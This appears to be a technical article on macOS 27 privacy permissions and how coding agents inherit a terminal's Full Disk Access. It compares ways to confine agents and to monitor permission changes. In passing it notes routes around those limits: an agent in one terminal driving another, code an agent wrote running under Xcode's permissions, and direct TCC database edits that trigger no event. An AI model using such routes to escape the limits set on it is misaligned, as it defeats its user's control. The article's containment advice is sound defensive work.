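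The third beta tells users more about what they are allowing. *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026) describes a feature called Private Folders, which a tester noticed on December 3. Before an app gets access to `~/Library/Mail` or `~/Library/Messages`, macOS shows how many emails or messages the folder contains and the date of the oldest. The dialog also warns that the app will be able to read future messages and to change, delete or export what it finds. Network and removable volumes have separate prompts.

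This leaves the user better informed when deciding. A count of 40,000 messages going back to 2014 is more concrete than the word "Messages". Without the warning about future messages, a user might also think they are sharing only what is in the folder today. But the dialog still describes the app's access. If the app is a terminal, the user would have to work out that an agent might use that access.

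Neto notes that Apple may change the feature before the final release.

### Terminals that already have Full Disk Access

The new dialogs appear only when a user approves a new request. In the post announcing beta 2, Apple told developers that "all app permissions previously granted by users will remain in effect."

A terminal that had Full Disk Access before the update therefore keeps it. Suppose someone approved Terminal in 2022, updates to macOS 27.3 and then installs their first coding agent. The agent can read everything the old permission covers, and the user never sees the folder choice, the red buttons or the message count. The new design doesn't reach the people most likely to have approved a terminal without thinking about agents.

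Apple had a good reason to keep existing permissions, because removing them could have caused backup scripts to miss files without their owners noticing. Repeated confirmations would have brought back the problem Lovejoy described. But a single reminder after the update, listing the apps that already had full access, would have avoided both problems.

In beta 2, the one visible indication that an app has Full Disk Access is an exclamation mark and a red stop sign beside it in the Files & Folders settings. A user has to open those settings to see them.

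Apple tells users who want to limit a terminal that already has Full Disk Access to remove it from the list and add it again with the + button. If macOS then offers the choice, they can select particular folders. It may be sensible to quit and reopen the terminal afterwards, as in earlier versions of macOS.

### Whether commands inherit the chosen folders

It is unclear whether commands run in a terminal app can use the folders a user has chosen for that app. Apple's support page doesn't mention terminals or command-line tools.

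Commands run in the terminal can probably also access the folders the user chooses for the terminal app. The user manages these new choices under Files & Folders, alongside permissions that commands already inherit from the terminal. Apple would have had to create an exception for the new choices to work differently.

Apple's Terminal may or may not get the Choose Folders button. This is harder to predict for Terminal than for iTerm because Apple has exempted Terminal from privacy rules before.

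Someone running the beta could test this by giving a terminal access to `~/Library/Mail` only, reopening it and running two commands:

```
ls ~/Library/Mail
ls ~/Library/Messages
```

If commands inherit access to the chosen folders, the first command should work and the second should fail. The user should run the test without an agent's Seatbelt profile, which could block either command regardless of the folders chosen.

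If inheritance works as expected, users could for the first time limit an agent's access by choosing folders, without removing all of the terminal's special access. A user who wants help with email could allow Mail and leave Messages protected. The choice would still apply to every program in the terminal, including the package installer. A user whose backup script copies the whole home folder would probably choose Bypass System Protections, which would again give the agent access to everything.

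### Praise for the new design

Several critics of the October announcement were relieved. Gruber, who had feared that Apple would go too far, wrote that the changes "give users *more*, not less, control over their Macs". He called the design very considered and thought the old settings looked slapdash in comparison. Viticci (2026) titled his piece *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. Dave Nanian, who develops the backup app SuperDuper, had found the October news ominous but reported that his app still seemed to work.

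Max Weinbach argued that the change makes macOS friendlier to agents. That is plausible for desktop agents, since a user who would never share everything might share one folder.

### Tsai's objections

Tsai accepts that users need clearer information, but he found serious problems in beta 2.

His main complaint is that macOS still has no programming interface that lets an app specify which folders it needs or check which ones the user has chosen. Kevin Grant, another developer, doubted that apps would handle every combination of folders properly and thought each app should be able to present the combination it needs.

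Beta 3 may have changed this. Pandey writes that Private Folders lets apps request particular folders, and Neto describes a dialog when an app asks for access. However, the tester mentions only what macOS displays when someone grants access, which could also happen when a user chooses a folder in System Settings. Neither Pandey nor Neto identifies a new interface for developers, so Tsai's objection may still stand.

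Such an interface would solve only part of the problem for a terminal. Apple advises users to contact an app's developer if they don't know which folders the app needs, but iTerm's developer can't know what someone's scripts or agents will read. Only the agent might be able to predict this, and TCC has no separate entry for it.

Tsai also wants a read-only option. An agent that searches messages for an address doesn't need to delete any, yet the permission allows both. Tsai is less worried about reading because he uses a network filter, Little Snitch, to stop most apps from sending data out. That defence doesn't work as well for an agent that relies on a remote model, because the agent has to send text out to work. A read-only permission would stop such an agent from changing or deleting the user's messages, but the agent could still disclose them.

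Granting access also takes more steps than before. Since macOS 10.15, apps that tried to open protected folders had usually appeared in the Full Disk Access list automatically, with a switch beside them. In beta 2, the user had to click the + button and find the app on the disk, and Apple had removed the option of dragging its icon into the list. The extra work may make some people reconsider, but it also makes users more dependent on the app's own instructions. Tsai had already identified this as a weakness in October, because a dishonest developer can exploit users who are used to following developers' directions through System Settings.

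macOS's permission lists are unreliable. Tsai's test Mac had several copies of his app, which appeared as indistinguishable entries under Files & Folders, and removing one removed them all. Some of his customers add an app to the Full Disk Access list, but it never appears there. Others approve an Automation prompt for an app that is then missing from the Automation list. A clearer dialog wouldn't guarantee that users could later withdraw a permission, because they may not be able to find it.

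## Giving an agent its own, narrower permissions

There are four practical ways to stop a coding agent from using the terminal's permissions. They differ in what they block and how much trouble they cause later.

| Set-up | What it blocks | What it breaks | Who sets it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal without Full Disk Access | Messages, Mail, Safari data and backups, for every command in the terminal | Backups and repairs that the user runs there | The user, in System Settings |
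| Second terminal for agents | The same data, for agents only | Little, if the user always picks the right app | The user, by installing another terminal |
| Agent that answers for itself | Use of any permission the user gave the terminal | Access the agent relied on, sometimes again after an update | The agent's developer, or the user with an extra tool |
| Separate user account | Files that only the main account may read, SSH keys included | Shared tools, logins and project folders | An administrator of the Mac |

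Only the separate account protects SSH keys. With the other three, the user also needs a Seatbelt rule that denies reading them.

### Removing Full Disk Access from the terminal

If someone needed Full Disk Access for a single job, the obvious choice is to turn off the terminal's switch and reopen the app. In the macOS 27.3 betas, the user may be able to choose particular folders instead.

The terminal keeps its other permissions, so if it can read Documents or control Mail, an agent running there can too. According to The Eclectic Light Company, a user on macOS 26.4 who has turned off the terminal's Documents switch and wants the permission prompt back has to remove the terminal's entry from Files and Folders, and may also need to log out or restart.

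A backup that the user starts from the terminal will now miss protected folders. One that `launchd` runs at night may be unaffected, because the terminal isn't responsible for it.

### A second terminal for agents

Someone who still needs Full Disk Access for backups can leave it enabled for Terminal and run agents in iTerm. TCC stores permission decisions separately for each app, so a newly installed iTerm starts without Terminal's permissions.

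The second terminal should be a different app, not a duplicate of the first. Two copies have the same bundle identifier, and macOS may not keep their permissions apart, as Tsai found with his own app.

The main weakness is that people forget. An agent started in the wrong window gets everything, and macOS shows no warning.

An agent in iTerm might also get Terminal to run a command for it, either by controlling Terminal, if the user has allowed iTerm to do that, or by using `open` on a script. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox should block both methods for sandboxed commands.

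### Starting the agent as its own responsible process

Disclaiming, in which a parent process starts a child that answers for itself, takes away all the terminal's permissions at once, including the camera and Automation. iTerm2 has an experimental option for this. The small tool in torarnv's *disclaim* does it for a single command in any terminal:

`disclaim claude`

macOS should then attribute the agent's commands to the agent, not to the terminal app. If the agent searches the Documents folder, TCC finds no decision about the agent and prompts the user.

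The name TCC records depends on how the developer packaged the agent. Some agents are JavaScript programs that run inside Node, a general-purpose JavaScript runtime. The responsible process would then be `node`, and a permission for `node` covers much more than one agent. OpenClaw's developers warn that if `node` has the Accessibility permission, any package that runs through the same copy of Node may be able to operate other apps. They advise users to remove a `node` entry from the Accessibility list and give the permission to a signed app instead. The same reasoning applies to file permissions.

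### The Claude agent in Xcode 26.3

Xcode 26.3 is an example of a vendor giving an agent its own identity. Apple's *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026) announced that developers could use Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex directly in Xcode.

*Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder* describes a developer who attached files from the Desktop to a chat. macOS asked whether the agent could access the Desktop, and the developer accidentally refused, so the agent could no longer open the files. The developer hadn't expected the prompt because Xcode's ordinary Claude chat, which isn't an agent, could already read attachments from the Desktop.

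The refusal was hard to undo. Claude Agent did not appear under Files and Folders in System Settings, so there was no switch to turn back on. When the developer looked in the user's TCC database, the decision was there under a file path instead of a bundle identifier:

`~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3/claude`

`tccutil` couldn't reset it either, because it accepts only bundle identifiers and rejected the path with the error "No such bundle identifier". The developer finally deleted the agent's records from the database with `sqlite3`, a tool for editing such databases, then stopped `tccd` and restarted Xcode.

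iClarified's *Apple Seeds Xcode 26.3 RC 2 With Claude 4.6 Support [Download]* (2026) reported a known issue in which refusing Claude or Codex access to a project in Desktop, Documents or Downloads blocks the agent until the user changes the permission in System Settings or moves the project. The issue was still present in the final release on February 26, according to iClarified's *Apple Releases Xcode 26.3 With Autonomous AI Agents, Claude 4.6 Support [Download]* (2026). This developer had no entry to change in System Settings, but moving the project should work.

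The separation did do what it was for. The developer had refused the agent without refusing Xcode, and the refusal held.

Giving an agent its own permissions limits only part of the risk, however. In *Agentic Coding and Privacy*, an Apple engineer explains that an agent in Xcode can run code either through command-line tools, which Xcode lets the user approve or block, or through the project itself, by writing code and then running tests on it. Xcode refuses to launch an agent when Xcode is running "in a highly elevated state", but the engineer leaves the rest to the user's judgement. If Xcode, rather than the agent, starts a test, TCC may not treat the agent as responsible for it, so denying Claude access might not deny it to code that Claude wrote.

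### When the version number in the path changes

TCC recorded a path that contains `26.3`. If a later Xcode installs the agent in a folder named `26.4`, TCC will probably treat it as a new program and ask again. The update would then undo the mistaken refusal, but also every permission the user had given.

The developer's thread doesn't cover what happens after an update. *macOS TCC permissions break when node binary path changes during update*, a third-party summary of a bug report, describes OpenClaw silently losing all its permissions when an update moved Node from version 24 to 25 and changed its path. The summary is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the way TCC stored the decisions about Claude.

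This should affect bundled apps less. OpenClaw's developers believe that TCC ties a permission to an app's path as well as its signature and bundle identifier. But Objective-See, which makes free security tools for the Mac, observes that TCC generally tracks apps by bundle identifier, since a user can easily move an app. The difference matters most for command-line agents, which often have only a path.

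### Repairing a refusal on macOS 27

The `sqlite3` repair does not work on macOS 27 with SIP turned on because, according to release notes that Tsai (2026) quotes, apps can no longer access the user's database directly. Turning off SIP would still allow the repair, but fixing a mistaken refusal does not justify losing that much protection.

Even before macOS 27, a user had to give the terminal Full Disk Access, the broadest permission, before it could edit the database to correct a narrower one.

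On macOS 27, someone in the same position could try resetting the whole category:

`tccutil reset SystemPolicyDesktopFolder`

Running the reset without a bundle identifier should clear the saved decision about Desktop access for every app, including the agent. Other apps would have to ask again. The service name is undocumented and such resets often fail, so copying the file into the project folder is more reliable.

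### OpenClaw's advice on stable identities

OpenClaw's developers call macOS permissions "fragile", and most of their advice is about keeping an app recognisable to the system. They recommend always running the app from the same location, keeping the same bundle identifier, and signing every build with an Apple developer certificate. If an app is signed "ad hoc", without a certificate, each build has a new identity and the user's earlier permission choices no longer apply.

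If prompts stop appearing, they suggest these steps:

1. Quit the app and remove its entry from Privacy & Security.
2. Open it again from the same location and grant the permission again.
3. If there is still no prompt, reset the permission with `tccutil`, for example `sudo tccutil reset ScreenCapture ai.openclaw.mac`.
4. Restart the Mac, because some permissions reappear only then.

The `tccutil` step works only because OpenClaw has a bundle identifier. Claude in Xcode 26.3 did not have one that the tool would accept.

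An app can also misreport its own permissions. OpenClaw may still report that Screen Recording permission is missing after the user has granted it, because macOS's quick check can return the old refusal. OpenClaw therefore checks again through the framework that captures the screen. If that doesn't help, the user has to quit and reopen the app.

Most of this advice is for whoever builds the agent. A user can't give someone else's command-line tool a stable signature, but they can avoid moving it and check its permissions after each update.

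### Cursor's lost access to Documents

Unreliable permissions can lead people to grant Full Disk Access. The user in *Cursor regularly loses Documents access on Mac* kept programming tools in `~/Documents/GitHub`. Every few days on macOS 15, commands such as `dart` stopped working in Cursor's terminal until the user restarted the editor. Opening a new terminal inside Cursor didn't fix the problem.

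Cursor's staff asked for screenshots, saw that Full Disk Access was off and suggested turning it on. The thread doesn't record whether this worked. If it did, it would have given Cursor, and any agent running in it, access to nearly everything rather than just one folder.

Moving the tools out of Documents would have been a better fix. When file reads hang, OpenClaw's developers likewise suggest moving the files to OpenClaw's own workspace folder, where macOS doesn't ask for permission.

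The user had not seen the problem in Visual Studio Code and suspected Cursor, but macOS may be part of the cause. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, from April 2026, Tsai describes having to approve the same apps' access to Documents repeatedly, as if TCC had not saved the earlier answers.

### Is a separate identity worth the trouble?

The argument for giving an agent its own identity is mostly about consent. When a prompt names "claude" instead of Terminal, the user can see that the agent is requesting access. The user can then refuse the agent and keep using the terminal or editor as before.

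The drawback of a separate identity is that it means more prompts, and people stop reading prompts that keep returning. The repeated "claude" prompts in *Permissions issue with Noteplan3 folder* began after an update to the Claude app. But repeated prompts aren't inevitable. In a later thread about *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"*, a user says that Claude Code needed only one approval to connect to Xcode, whereas Cursor kept triggering prompts.

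A separate identity is clearly better than borrowing a terminal's permissions when the agent comes as a signed app with a bundle identifier. Such an agent should appear in System Settings, and `tccutil` can reset its permissions. A bare program in a folder named after its version has neither advantage, and its user may be unable to find a permission decision, let alone change it.

For most people who run a command-line agent, a second terminal is the better choice for now. The prompts name the wrong program, but the permissions are narrow, they survive the agent's updates, and the user can see and change them. Disclaiming suits people who don't want the agent to have any of the terminal's permissions and don't mind making repairs.

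### A separate user account

If the agent runs under its own macOS account, Unix permissions stop it from reading the main user's Documents, Messages database or SSH keys. Full Disk Access can't override those permissions, so the restriction applies whichever terminal the agent runs in.

A new account can start with some permissions already granted. macOS records Full Disk Access in the system-wide database, so if Terminal has it in one account, it should have it in the others too. An agent running in Terminal under the new account could then read all of that account's protected data, though there should be almost none.

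An administrator has to create the account. It should be a standard account, so that it can't use `sudo`. The user can log in to it separately or switch to it inside a terminal. Logging in separately is safer, because macOS may still apply the permissions of a terminal in the main user's session when the agent tries to use the microphone or record the screen.

Sharing the project is the main inconvenience. If both accounts edit the same folder, each will sometimes create files that the other can't change. Giving the agent its own copy of the code and exchanging changes through git is usually simpler. The agent also needs any tools the user installed in the main home folder, and its own settings and logins. Separate logins let the user give the agent's account a key to one code repository instead of all of them.

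The separation depends on each file's access settings. Folders the user created at the top level of the home folder may be open to other accounts, and macOS can ignore file ownership on external drives. Trying to list a few sensitive folders from the agent's account will show whether they are open.

### Checking which app answers

After changing a set-up, a user can repeat the `launchctl` check from Qt's experiment on the running agent, with its process ID in place of 4321:

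`sudo launchctl procinfo 4321 | grep responsible`

The path should be the second terminal's if the agent runs in one, or the agent's own if the agent is disclaimed. If the path ends in `node`, any permission the user grants will also cover other JavaScript programs.

The next step is to test access to real files. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, Elliott advised making such checks as close to the real work as possible. For an agent, this means having it run `ls ~/Library/Messages` itself, instead of typing the command in another window. The agent's Seatbelt profile should be off for the test; otherwise, the profile could cause a refusal.

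TCC's log messages explain the result. This command displays them as they arrive:

`/usr/bin/log stream --level debug --predicate 'subsystem == "com.apple.TCC"'`

The log has a lot in it, so it helps to know what to search for. These entries come from The Eclectic Light Company's extracts for macOS 26.4.

| Text in the log | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `AttributionChain` | Names the process that wants access and, in some entries, a separate responsible process |
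| `service=` | The permission TCC is checking |
| `AUTHREQ_PROMPTING` | TCC is about to ask the user |
| `AUTHREQ_RESULT` | The decision, with `authValue=2` for allowed and `authValue=0` for denied |

A number labelled `msgID` links the request to its result. TCC checks Full Disk Access first, so a refusal of that check doesn't mean the read failed.

Apple can change these messages at any time. Objective-See quotes the developers of Kronos, a security tool that relied on the messages, complaining that they were using "debug log messages from a private Apple service".

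### Permission-change events since macOS 15.4

macOS 15.4 gave security tools a more formal source of information. Their interface, Endpoint Security, gained an event called `tcc_modify`, which reports that someone has granted or revoked a permission. A user can watch for it without writing any code:

`sudo eslogger tcc_modify`

The terminal that runs this command needs Full Disk Access, so it should not be the one that runs agents.

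Objective-See tested the event in a beta of macOS 15.4 by giving Full Disk Access to KnockKnock, one of its own apps. The event listed the service, the app's bundle identifier, the program that made the change and the reason for it. Turning the permission off produced another event. This is useful for someone worried about an agent or a script changing permissions unnoticed.

The event reports only changes to permissions, so if Terminal has had Full Disk Access since 2022, an agent can read the Messages database today without causing an event. A refusal may not cause one either. When malware tried to take screenshots and TCC refused without a prompt, Objective-See found a log message but no event.

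Like System Settings, the event also identifies the terminal app but not the program running in it. When Objective-See ran another malicious program, `xcc`, from Terminal, the program's check of the Accessibility permission caused an event that named only `com.apple.Terminal`. A security tool could not have distinguished that check from a coding agent's by the event alone.

Idan reported in *New TCC Modify syestem extension event doesn't send svent* that editing the user's TCC database directly could add a microphone permission without triggering any event. On those versions, a program with root and Full Disk Access could therefore change permissions unobserved. The protected database in macOS 27 should prevent this.

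### What organisations can enforce under macOS 27

Since macOS 10.14, an organisation that manages its Macs remotely has been able to install configuration profiles that grant or refuse privacy permissions for particular programs. If two profiles conflict, the refusal applies.

In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a developer found that an existing profile could still grant Full Disk Access in macOS 27 beta 5. An organisation should therefore be able to use a profile to deny Full Disk Access to Terminal and other terminal apps on every Mac, though the developer tested only a grant.

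Control over Accessibility is weaker. According to Apple's documentation, which Quinn quotes in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, these profiles can no longer grant that permission in macOS 27.0. The betas were inconsistent. One team found that beta 5 accepted the profile but ignored it. Another saw the grant work on a freshly erased Mac, but users could now turn it off. Quinn replied that this was intended: "We really want the user to be in control here."

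Administrators objected that employees could now switch off security software without anyone noticing. That is a reasonable concern for monitoring tools that a company must run. For coding agents, however, user control is a benefit, because an employee can stop an agent from operating other apps even if the company approved it. In a later beta, one tester found that users could not turn off the permission when a profile gave it to a command-line program instead of an ordinary app. The tester thought this was a bug. Until Apple fixes it, staff may be unable to turn off Accessibility for a command-line agent if their company granted it.

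Apple's replacement lets an organisation list the permissions an app needs and give a reason, according to *WWDC26 app management updates*, which describes pre-release features. When the app first opens, macOS asks the user to approve them in one prompt, with Allow as the default button. The list can include Accessibility, the camera and the microphone, but not Full Disk Access or protected folders. The combined prompt may also fail to replace the individual ones. In *AppSettings DDM is not working as expected to enable the accessibility permission*, a developer clicked Allow and still received the usual Accessibility prompt. Developers of background programs had another problem, because their software has no window and users never open it. A command-line agent may have the same problem.

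macOS 27 also lets organisations control which programs can run on supervised Macs, the ones they own and manage most closely. Administrators can allow or block a program by its developer's Team ID or by a digest of its code, among other things. A company could use this to ban an unapproved agent. It would not narrow what an approved agent can read, because macOS always permits most of its own tools, and `cat` is enough to open a file.

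If an employee starts the agent in a terminal, a profile that denies permissions to the agent's program should have no effect, because TCC normally checks the terminal's permissions instead. To restrict agents in terminals, an organisation has to restrict the terminals themselves or require an agent that has TCC check its own permissions.
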